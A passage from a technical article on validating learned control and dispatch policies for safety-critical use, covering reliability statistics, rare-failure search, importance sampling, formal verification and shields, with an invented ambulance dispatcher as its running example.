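where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour of operation, t the length of a mission in hours and P the permitted probability of failure. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. The invented dispatcher makes about ten decisions an hour over a 12-hour shift. If the simulator needs a tenth of a second for each, a policy exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 would fail after about 33 hours of computing on average. Even for a limit of one in a billion, 1,000 processors would take less than five months. Importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so, can reduce this further.

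Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, and that checking each answer adds time. For the dispatcher, building an adequate simulator is harder than finding the time to test. To support a claim of one failure in a billion shifts, the simulator would have to include every kind of event that causes failures at that rate, but the team has records of only 730 shifts a year.

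### Using prior evidence

The argument so far assumes the testers know nothing about the system beforehand. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian inference to study how much prior knowledge would help. This method starts from a stated belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They found that, for an observer with no prior belief, after a run of length t₀ without failures the chance of a further failure-free run of length t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so another run as long as the first has a 50% chance of being failure-free.

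After 29,956 live shifts without a failure, such an observer would give the ambulance service a 98% chance of getting through the next year without one. If 50 similar counties adopted the policy, the observer would give only a 45% chance that all of them would get through the year without a failure.

A strong prior belief in the system's reliability changes the estimate, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify one. A tester who has only a thousand hours for testing and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially believe that before starting.

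Later researchers replied that an assessor doesn't need to specify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value". Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence, so it adds no unstated optimistic assumptions.

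The calculation is short for a clean test. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the ambulance policy fails at most once in 100,000 shifts. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts probability θ on exactly that rate, ε, and the rest just above the limit, p. After n clean shifts, the confidence that the policy meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

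| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean shifts for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Years of live running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 | 45 |
| 80% | about 17,300 | 24 |
| 90% | about 8,300 | 11 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Good prior evidence can cut the testing by nearly three-quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the road testing required for a driverless car to a feasible amount. But the amount of testing depends heavily on the prior. As the bottom row of the table shows, a team that raises its prior confidence from 90% to 95% without new evidence no longer has to test at all.

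The dispute is therefore about where the prior confidence comes from. One source is a record of success with similar products, for which Littlewood and Strigini give a formula. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. A success here is a policy known to fail at most once in 100,000 shifts, and establishing that by testing takes about 300,000 shifts without a failure for each policy.

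Prior confidence can also come from design and verification evidence, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which defends the conservative method, notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of obtaining that evidence. The simulated tests could provide the prior confidence instead, with live shifts as the new data. This is reasonable only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator, and no number of simulated shifts can show whether that trust is justified.

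The failure rate has to be estimated again after retraining, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests to use the same version of the software that the claim is about. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry over some credit from the old version. These assume that the change was an improvement, which needs separate evidence when the change is a retrained neural network.

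## Searching for rare failures

A policy that fails once in 100,000 shifts takes an average of about 100,000 simulated shifts to produce its first failure. The walking-robot policy in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so collecting 100 failures by plain simulation would take about 280,000 runs. A search finds failures faster by using the results of earlier runs to choose harder conditions for the next ones.

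### Three separate tasks

Simulators draw many things at random, such as where the next call comes from or whether an ambulance breaks down. Testers call these disturbances. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, define three tasks for a tester who can run a system but not analyse its internals:

- Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
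- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.
- Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all the failing sequences.

A tester can succeed at one task and still learn little about the others. Suppose the invented dispatcher's most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a million per shift, and 500 others each have a probability of one in two million. The policy then fails about once in 4,000 shifts, a rate the tester could not infer from the most likely sequence alone.

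### Finding any failure

A search needs a score that shows how close a successful run came to failing. For aircraft, this can be the smallest distance between them. For the ambulance service, it could be how many of the 30 minutes that a district may go uncovered were left at the end of the shift.

Corso and colleagues warn that a score combining several quantities can depend on their units. One minute is half of the ambulance service's limit for unassigned calls but only a thirtieth of its limit for uncovered districts, so the team should measure each margin as a fraction of its own limit. Otherwise, the search may neglect unassigned calls.

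Standard optimisation methods can then look for the lowest score. A genetic algorithm, for example, combines and alters the shifts that came closest to failure. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next run, which helps when each simulation is slow.

Combining simulators with different levels of detail can also save time. In tests on automated driving, *SimFusion* (2026) found failures up to three times as fast on average as a search that used only the detailed simulator. It averaged 44 seconds per confirmed failure, or 62 seconds including the one-time training of a predictor. A search that relied on a learned approximation of the simulator averaged 99 seconds.

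### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system fails under bad enough conditions. A search that is free to place ten cardiac arrests in one village will defeat every dispatcher, and the team will learn nothing about the policy. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by looking for likely failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method, which works as follows:

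1. The tester writes down a probability p(x | s) for each disturbance x in each state s.
2. At every step, a second agent, the adversary, chooses the disturbance that the simulator would otherwise draw at random. The policy under test responds as usual.
3. The adversary receives a reward of log p(x | s) for each step. At the end, it receives a bonus R if the system failed, or a penalty d if it did not, where d measures how far the run was from failure.
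4. Over many runs, reinforcement learning changes the adversary's choices to increase its total reward. The search returns the run with the highest total.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences score higher. A failure that needs three disturbances with probability 0.01 each scores 3 ln 0.01 = −13.8, before the bonus. One that needs two disturbances with probability 0.02 each scores −7.8, so it ranks higher. The bonus must be large enough that the adversary causes a failure first and only then looks for a more likely one.

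The method also works on simulators whose internal state is inaccessible. The adversary then chooses the seeds of the random-number generator, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and uses most of its runs on branches that have scored well, while still trying less-explored ones.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

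Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed its decision policy in advance from a model of aircraft encounters and stored it as a large table, rather than training a neural network. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

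For the two-aircraft tests, the researchers drew 100 starting positions from a statistical model based on US radar data and ran 2,000 search iterations from each. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after each later one. The team also compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the system it was due to replace, using a differential search, which looks for situations where one system fails and the other does not.

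| Search | Starting positions | Positions that led to a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues ran tree search and plain random simulation for the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

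Many of the two-aircraft failures combined several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft failures, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

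The search's 18% does not estimate how often ACAS X would fail in normal use. A later version had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure, across almost six million simulated encounters without an adversary. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) reports that a trained adversary caused failures 97% of the time in a later test on a version for small drones. That shows how effective the adversary was, but not how often the drones would come too close in normal use.

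The likelihood scores are also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give one near-collision a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and suggest that such values can serve as a relative measure of likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino reject even relative comparisons. They have the stronger case when testers want to know which type of failure is more common, because a density describes one exact sequence of manoeuvres and leaves out similar sequences that also fail. Its value also changes if the tester switches from feet to metres.

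### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen from runs in which disturbances are more common than in reality. Let p(x) be the real probability of a sequence x, q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, and f(x) equal 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

P = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The second form is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over runs of the altered simulator. Each failing run therefore counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, and this ratio is called its weight. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every failing sequence that can really happen.

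Suppose an ambulance shift fails only when three disturbances coincide: a blocked main road, an ambulance breakdown and a burst of calls from one district. The disturbances are independent and each has a probability of 0.01, so the true failure rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. The team raises each probability to 0.5.

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each disturbance | 0.01 | 0.5 |
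| Share of runs that fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Weight of a failing run | 1 | (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 |
| Runs needed for a relative standard error of about 9% | 114 million | 800 |

If 100 of the 800 runs fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.000008 / 800, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is √(0.875/100), about 9%. With 100 processors and ten seconds per shift, the 800 runs take 80 seconds. Plain simulation would take 132 days to reach the same relative error.

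Lipkis and Agogino tested a combination of search and importance sampling on a simulated aircraft that drifts in gusts as it approaches a runway. The aircraft never steers, so they could calculate its exact chance of missing the runway, which is about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. They trained an adversary for 25,000 episodes and then ran ten million weighted episodes with disturbances close to those it chose. The estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would have needed about 2.5 trillion episodes to produce one failure. Estimates made with an only partly trained adversary were consistently too low.

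### Choosing what to make more common

In practice, the team has to learn from the simulator which disturbances to make more likely, which the ambulance example assumed it already knew. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of simulations, keeps those closest to failure, changes the probabilities to make similar runs more common, and repeats. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into less rare stages. If one shift in 100 leaves a district uncovered for 10 minutes, one in 100 of those reaches 20 minutes, and one in 100 of those passes 30, the overall rate is one in a million. The team can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand runs.

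Long episodes make importance sampling harder because each run's weight is the product of the weights from all its steps. Suppose each of the dispatcher's 120 decisions has a 1% chance of a disturbance, and the team raises that to 10% for every decision. The weights then vary so much that a million runs carry about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones. Raising the probability only in states where a disturbance could matter helps. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) did this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* and got more accurate estimates than older methods on four test systems.

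*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a single method for all three tasks. The method fits a statistical map of where a system fails, then does the importance sampling on the map, which is much faster than running the system. The paper applies it to a neural network that detects runways, and the results are supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. That test varied only two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. An ambulance shift has hundreds of inputs, and such maps become hard to fit as inputs are added.

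*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to rare actions by language-model agents, where the randomness comes from the agent rather than its surroundings. The method alters the model's weights to make the rare action more common. The paper tests it on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

### A storm that causes all three disturbances

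The estimate of one in a million depends on the three disturbances being independent. Suppose that in one shift out of 1,000, a storm brings down trees across the main road, damages an ambulance and injures people in one district. All three disturbances happen together, and the shift fails. If each disturbance has a probability of about 0.9% in the other shifts, its overall rate is still 1%.

The true failure rate is now slightly over one in 1,000, about ten times the service's limit of one in 10,000 and 1,000 times the estimate. But if the team's simulator still draws the disturbances independently, the 800 runs produce the same estimate as before, one in a million with a standard error of 9%.

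The service's records may not reveal the mistake either. In a year of 730 shifts, each disturbance appears about seven times, as expected, and there is a 48% chance that no such storm occurs. Ten years of records would be much more informative, because if the disturbances were independent, the chance of all three ever occurring together in 7,300 shifts would be about 0.7%. Seeing them together even once would be a strong reason to look for a common cause.

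Once the team knows about storms, it adds them to the simulator as a separate event, raises their probability from 0.001 to 0.5, and gives each storm run a weight of 0.002 to compensate. With the other disturbances still raised in ordinary shifts, 800 runs now give an estimate of the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 3.5%. This doesn't include any error in the assumed storm frequency. If storms are twice as common as the team assumed, the true failure rate is also twice the estimate.

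Treating disturbances as independent can also distort the results of adaptive stress testing. The combination scores −13.8 under that assumption, but ln 0.001 = −6.9 when the model includes the storm, so a failure that should be near the top of the list could end up far down it. Lipkis and Agogino warn that leaving out even a small correlation between steps can make a real type of failure impossible to discover.

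### Failure types that the sampling misses

Importance sampling can also go wrong when the probabilities are right but the altered simulator makes the wrong events more likely. Suppose the policy also fails whenever a software update scrambles its list of stations, which happens in one shift out of 100,000. The simulator includes these updates, but the team didn't raise their probability. The true failure rate is about 11 in a million, but there is a 99% chance that none of the 800 runs includes a bad update. In that case, the team would report one in a million, again with a standard error of about 9%.

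If a bad update occurred in a run without the other three disturbances, that run would have a weight of (0.99/0.5)³, or about 7.8. The estimate would jump from one in a million to almost one in 100. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows mathematically how missing an important group of failures can make an estimate much too low while its reported error is small.

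One precaution is to draw some runs from the unaltered simulator. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* and derive an upper confidence bound that holds even if the altered part misses some failures. If half the runs are unaltered, no weight can exceed 2, but the relative standard error in the ambulance example without the software fault rises from 9% to about 14%.

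The bound is much weaker than the estimate. With 800 importance-sampled runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.2%, whereas 800 plain runs without a failure would give 0.37%. Most of the 2.2% allows for heavily weighted failures that the runs may have missed. In Dietrich and colleagues' test on a car's cruise control, their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the plain one as the number of runs grew. But this advantage depends on having enough runs that plain simulation would also see failures. For a very rare failure, importance sampling can give a good estimate with far fewer runs than it needs to support a strong guarantee.

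### Implausible and repeated failures

Many of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found were unlikely to happen in practice. Some required a pilot to manoeuvre sharply towards the other aircraft just before they passed. The simulator made this seem more likely than it is because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots normally receive. In another case, it was unclear whether aircraft could reach the starting positions. Someone with operational experience therefore has to review each failure. Reviewers can also dismiss a failure too quickly. A blocked road, a breakdown and a burst of calls in the same shift may look far-fetched, but a storm could cause all three.

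Searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly. According to Lipkis and Agogino, if adaptive stress testing runs long enough, its best results all become slight variations of one failure. Comparisons between systems therefore depend on the counting method. In their differential searches, Lee and colleagues found 28 failing paths for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, and report the difference as 39%. But the ACAS X paths came from 10 starting positions and the TCAS paths from 22, so counted by starting position, TCAS had more than twice as many.

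*Dynasto* (2026), which tests driving systems, counts failures more systematically. It discards invalid failures and duplicates, groups the rest by similarity and counts the groups. It found up to 70% more groups than the methods it was compared with. For the ambulance team, 500 failing shifts that all begin with the same blocked road are probably one problem.

A search can also keep finding a common failure and miss rarer ones. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained a single model to generate collisions at a four-way junction. Collisions with cars from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed those with cars from other directions, so the paper had to train a separate model for each direction. The ambulance team could likewise run a separate search for each failure rule, district and time of day.

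Some search methods miss whole types of failure because they can represent only simple patterns. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that in another junction test, the cross-entropy method missed two prominent groups of collisions. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, covered about 80% of the failures. The researchers could measure this because plain simulation had produced enough collisions for comparison, but no such set of failures is available for a policy that fails once in a million shifts.

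### When a search finds nothing

One failing shift proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether near-collisions were impossible from the 82 two-aircraft starting positions where they found none, or whether their search had missed them.

The 3/n bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure doesn't apply to a search, because the adversary chooses the runs and the bound requires them to be drawn at random from the operating conditions. Nearly all of the runs in a search of 100,000 can be small variations of one harmless situation. Lipkis and Agogino suggest running a separate plain simulation to get an upper bound, even if no failures occur in it.

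When a search finds no failures, the team can learn more by checking what the search tried. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, reports separately how many tests were valid, how many exposed the robot to the intended hazard, and how many ended in a safety violation. If the ambulance search was meant to block roads while calls were waiting but did so in only three runs, the team learns almost nothing about blocked roads from the lack of failures.

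The team can also test the search on a policy with a known fault. For example, it could modify a copy of the dispatcher to ignore one station whenever two ambulances are at the hospital, then run the same search with the same computing time. If the search misses this fault, finding no failures in the real policy is only weak evidence that it has none. Finding the fault gives the team some reason to think the search would find similar faults, but not other kinds.

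Even a search that passes these checks covers only the disturbances in the simulator, and only some of their combinations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how such systems gain regulatory approval, notes that stress testing and failure-probability estimation may not cover every scenario, so they cannot guarantee how a system will perform.

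## Proving properties and testing the safeguards around the policy

Failures may exist even if a search finds none. Formal verification can sometimes rule them out by proving mathematically that a policy has a property for every input in a stated set, under a stated model of the system around it. When the ambulance team can't get a proof, it can add a safeguard, a check outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A fallback takes over when the safeguard rejects the policy's choice or the policy responds too late. The safeguard and the fallback both need their own tests.

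### What a proof covers

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the problem using a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The property to prove is that no input in X makes f produce an output in Y. A verification program searches for an input that violates this property and, if it finds one, returns it as a counterexample. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds for all of X, even when X is infinite.

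For the invented dispatcher, X could contain every state in which a life-threatening call is waiting, one suitable ambulance is less than 15 minutes away and another is more than 15. Y would contain the outputs that rank the farther ambulance first. A proof would cover every combination of the other inputs, including those that no simulated shift has produced. It would still depend on accurate journey-time estimates.

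Many verifiers work by calculating bounds on the network's output. Suppose the policy prefers the nearer ambulance whenever y is positive, where

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.1

and x lies between 0 and 1. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.4 and 1.1. This is inconclusive, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

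Splitting the range at 0.5 proves that the output is always positive. Below 0.5, the second term is zero and y lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Above 0.5, y lies between 0.1 and 1.1. A real network has many ReLUs, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

A mistake in writing down the property can reverse the result. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot that must not drive forward when an obstacle is ahead. They define Y as the unsafe outputs, but their printed formula for Y describes the safe ones, in which turning scores higher than going forward. A program using this formula would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned. As with a definition of failure, a team can catch such mistakes by first trying the property on policies known to break or obey it.

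### Checking several decisions in a row

Some failures, such as leaving a district uncovered for too long, build up over many decisions. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues built whiRL to check for such failures (*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, 2021). It combines neural-network verification with bounded model checking, which looks for any sequence of at most k states that breaks a requirement.

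The user supplies the network, the range of each input and three conditions. I(x) is true if the system can start in state x. T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x, given what the network does in x. B(x) is true if x is a bad state. The tool joins k copies of the network together and asks a verifier whether any states x₁ to xₖ satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and [B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)].

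whiRL checks whether any sequence of up to k states reaches a bad state. Even if none does, a longer sequence might. To check that something good eventually happens, whiRL looks for a loop of states in which that never happens.

The condition T models the outside world. Since the world is hard to describe exactly, the user can make T permissive, allowing everything that can really happen and some things that can't. A proof is still valid because it covers every real case. A counterexample may be impossible in practice, so someone should replay it in the simulator. The dangerous error is leaving something real out of T, for the same reason that omissions in a testbed are dangerous.

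Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to three systems. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster.

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, does not keep the same rate forever | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raises the rate | Violated at k = 2 |
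| Aurora | When many packets are lost, lowers the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | When many packets are lost, eventually lowers the rate | No violation up to k = 8; no answer at 9 or 10 |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, does not play the whole video at the lowest quality | Violated at every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads, does not keep choosing higher quality | No violation from k = 2 to 8 |
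| DeepRM | Four rules about when to start a job | One proved, three violated at k = 1 |

In one Aurora counterexample, the network kept lowering its sending rate until it reached the minimum and stayed there, although conditions were excellent.

The DeepRM rules are the most closely related to scheduling. If the cluster is half full and five small jobs are waiting, the policy must start one. If the cluster is empty and one large job is waiting, the policy must start it. If the cluster is full, the policy must wait, whether the queue holds five small jobs or five large ones. The paper lists the first rule as proved and the second as violated, but the sentence explaining the first result describes the second rule, so it is unclear which of the two holds.

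Both rules about a full cluster were violated on either reading. A simple check that rejects jobs too big for the free space would prevent those violations, but it wouldn't stop a policy from leaving an empty cluster idle, because waiting is always permitted. The invented dispatcher's check for busy ambulances has the same weakness, since it can stop the policy from sending one but can't make the policy answer a call.

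### The limits of size and horizon

Aurora's network has only 48 neurons, but checking its fourth requirement took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, the tool hit its 24-hour time limit. Checking t decisions by a network of n neurons is like checking one network of t × n neurons, and the worst-case time grows as 2 to the power of t × n.

The invented dispatcher makes about ten decisions an hour, so eight decisions cover 48 minutes. The rule against leaving a district without cover for more than 30 minutes applies to the total over the whole shift, which is about 120 decisions. Even with a faster verifier, a permissive model of incoming calls would probably produce counterexamples that no dispatcher could avoid.

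Eliyahu and colleagues verified altered versions of the three systems. They replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrained it, because their verifier could not handle the originals. They also trained versions of Pensieve and DeepRM that always choose the same action in the same state. In general, a proof covers only the exact network that was verified, so a retrained network has to be verified again.

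More training may not repair a violation. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The requirements the final network met already held after the first episode, and the others never held. They suspect that the reward penalised some bad behaviour heavily and other bad behaviour too little. If so, the remedy is to change the reward or add a safeguard.

### Decima and later work

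Decima is a learned scheduler for clusters that run Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. Eliyahu and colleagues listed Decima's size but did not verify it. A year later, in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) verified Decima with a tool they built called vegas.

A Spark job is a graph of stages, some of which must wait for others to finish. Decima uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected stages and then scores each stage that is ready to run. Decima runs the highest-scoring stage next. Eliyahu and colleagues count only 48 neurons in Decima, but networks that repeatedly pass information this way typically have more than 100 layers when written out in full. Verifiers of the time typically handled fewer than 20.

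With so many layers, bounds calculated from input to output become too loose to prove much, so vegas also works backwards from the output. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that scores two stages, aiming to prove that the second always scores higher. Forward bounds alone are inconclusive. The tool then assumes the opposite and works backwards to find that one value inside the network would have to be −1.5 or less. The forward bounds keep that value between −0.1 and 1, so no input can satisfy both conditions. This proves the property without splitting the problem into cases.

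Wu and colleagues used vegas to check whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misdescribing them. They proved this in many cases but found others where it fails. Each proof is local, so it covers a limited range of inputs rather than every workload the cluster might receive. For sequences of decisions, vegas examines the possible sequences one by one and reuses calculations that don't change between steps.

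Marzari and colleagues report that, by 2026, tools for verifying single decisions were the most mature, while multi-step proofs still required a lot of computation. Only three of the methods in their comparison table cover more than one decision. When a tool computes bounds over several steps, the bounds loosen at each step, so the tool often cannot prove or disprove a property over a long horizon.

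Some researchers bound the probability of an unsafe action within a set of inputs, which is easier than proving that no unsafe action can occur. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* combines local safety evidence with the frequency of each task to estimate overall reliability. As with importance sampling, that reliability estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies.

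Another approach is to train a second network to mark out a safe set of states, then prove that no single step can take the system out of that set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays in it. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the difficulty to verifying the second network.

### A learned classifier with checkable answers

Checking an answer can be much easier than proving that a network always gives the right one. Baruah, Ekberg and Sudvarg (2025), in *Learning-assisted schedulability analysis*, used this idea to predict whether a set of recurring tasks is schedulable, meaning that a processor can run it without ever missing a deadline. Wrongly classifying a set as schedulable can cause an accident, while the opposite error means rejecting a workable set.

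Baruah and colleagues first trained networks to answer yes or no directly when asked whether a set of tasks was schedulable. On sets of four tasks, the networks were more than 95% accurate, but about 2% of all the sets tested were unschedulable and accepted anyway. The researchers therefore trained a different network to predict the longest time each task could take to finish, and wrote an ordinary program to check the predictions.

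The check relies on a known formula. Each task i has a longest running time Cᵢ, a minimum gap Tᵢ between its starts, and a deadline Dᵢ. Under fixed-priority scheduling, the processor always runs the waiting task with the highest priority. The set is schedulable if every task has a response time Rᵢ, no greater than Dᵢ, that satisfies

Rᵢ ≥ Cᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where the sum covers the higher-priority tasks j and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

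Suppose the lowest-priority task runs for 3 milliseconds and has a deadline of 12 milliseconds. One other task runs for 1 millisecond every 4 milliseconds, and another runs for 2 milliseconds every 6. If the network predicts a response time of 10, the right-hand side is 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10, so the prediction passes. A prediction of 11 also passes, but 9 fails because the right-hand side is still 10. If the deadline were 9, the program would reject the task set whatever the network predicted.

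For this reason, Baruah and colleagues penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. With four tasks, accuracy was 85.1% before the check and 82.7% after it. The check removed every false "yes", but the system identified only 74.1% of the schedulable sets. When the researchers generated the task sets differently, accuracy fell to 66.1%. The guarantee against a false "yes" still held because it doesn't depend on the training data, though it does require the running times Cᵢ to be true maximums.

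On a small industrial computer, the exact calculation took nearly 70 milliseconds in its slowest case, over 1,000 times its own average. The network was no faster on average, at up to about 0.6 milliseconds, but it never took more than one millisecond. This makes it useful where a system has to decide quickly every time whether to accept a new task.

The method works only if a short calculation can confirm a "yes" answer. Problems with this property form the complexity class NP. Fixed-priority scheduling on one processor is in NP, but earliest-deadline-first scheduling, which always runs the task with the nearest deadline, almost certainly isn't. A single time interval in which the work due exceeds the time available is enough to prove a "no" for earliest-deadline-first scheduling. Safety depends on confirming a "yes", which would require a program to check that no such interval exists, and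 the number of intervals to check can grow exponentially.

### How a shield filters actions

A shield applies the same idea to a policy's actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate one from a model of the environment. The calculation starts with the unsafe states. It then marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the policy does, the environment could force the system into an unsafe or dangerous state. It repeats this step until it finds no more dangerous states. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of the unsafe and dangerous states.

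Suppose the ambulance team wants at least one ambulance near a remote village at all times. In a simple model, the policy can send one away, keep them all or recall one. Then at most one call comes in, which takes one ambulance. A recalled ambulance arrives only after any such call.

| Ambulances near the village | Send one away | Keep them all | Recall one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
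| 3 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| 1 | No safe action | No safe action | No safe action |

When the village has one ambulance left, it is still covered, but the state is dangerous because a single call would remove that cover before another ambulance could arrive. If two are left, the policy has to recall another, because a call would otherwise leave only one.

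Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a policy. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the policy chooses. Neither changes the policy's behaviour as long as the policy chooses only safe actions.

The guarantee holds only if the model matches reality. If two calls arrive in one step when two ambulances are near the village, the village loses its cover even though the shield worked as designed. The model's size is also a problem. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but ten ambulances with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ combinations. The team would have to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety and simplify the rest.

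If no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield can allow actions with a small risk. It permits an action if the policy could still keep the probability of an unsafe state within a threshold by acting as safely as possible afterwards, but the policy may not act that way. In an example from the paper, an action has a 10% chance of ending badly and the threshold is 10%. The shield allows the action at every step because the policy could always act safely later. A policy that takes it four times in a row has a 34% chance of a bad outcome. For the invented dispatcher, a threshold of one in 10,000 per decision could allow failures in about 1.2% of shifts, roughly 120 times the service's limit.

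The designers also have to decide what the system does if it reaches a state with no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed response such as braking or landing. An ambulance service has no such option because emergency calls keep coming in.

### A scheduler with a reference schedule

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard whose fallback is provably safe. The scheduler assigns work to six simulated chips that run neural networks. Hard jobs recur at known times and must always meet their deadlines. Soft jobs arrive unpredictably and may be late.

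Before operation starts, the system calculates a reference schedule that contains only the hard jobs and meets all their deadlines even if every step takes its maximum time. During operation, a learned policy proposes what to run next every 5 milliseconds, mixing hard and soft jobs. The safeguard accepts a proposal only if:

- it is valid in itself, with no chip doing two things at once and every step in the right order
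- every hard job that ends within it meets its deadline
- it completes all the hard steps that the reference schedule would have completed by then
- no step finishes too late for the next step of the same job to start at its reference time.

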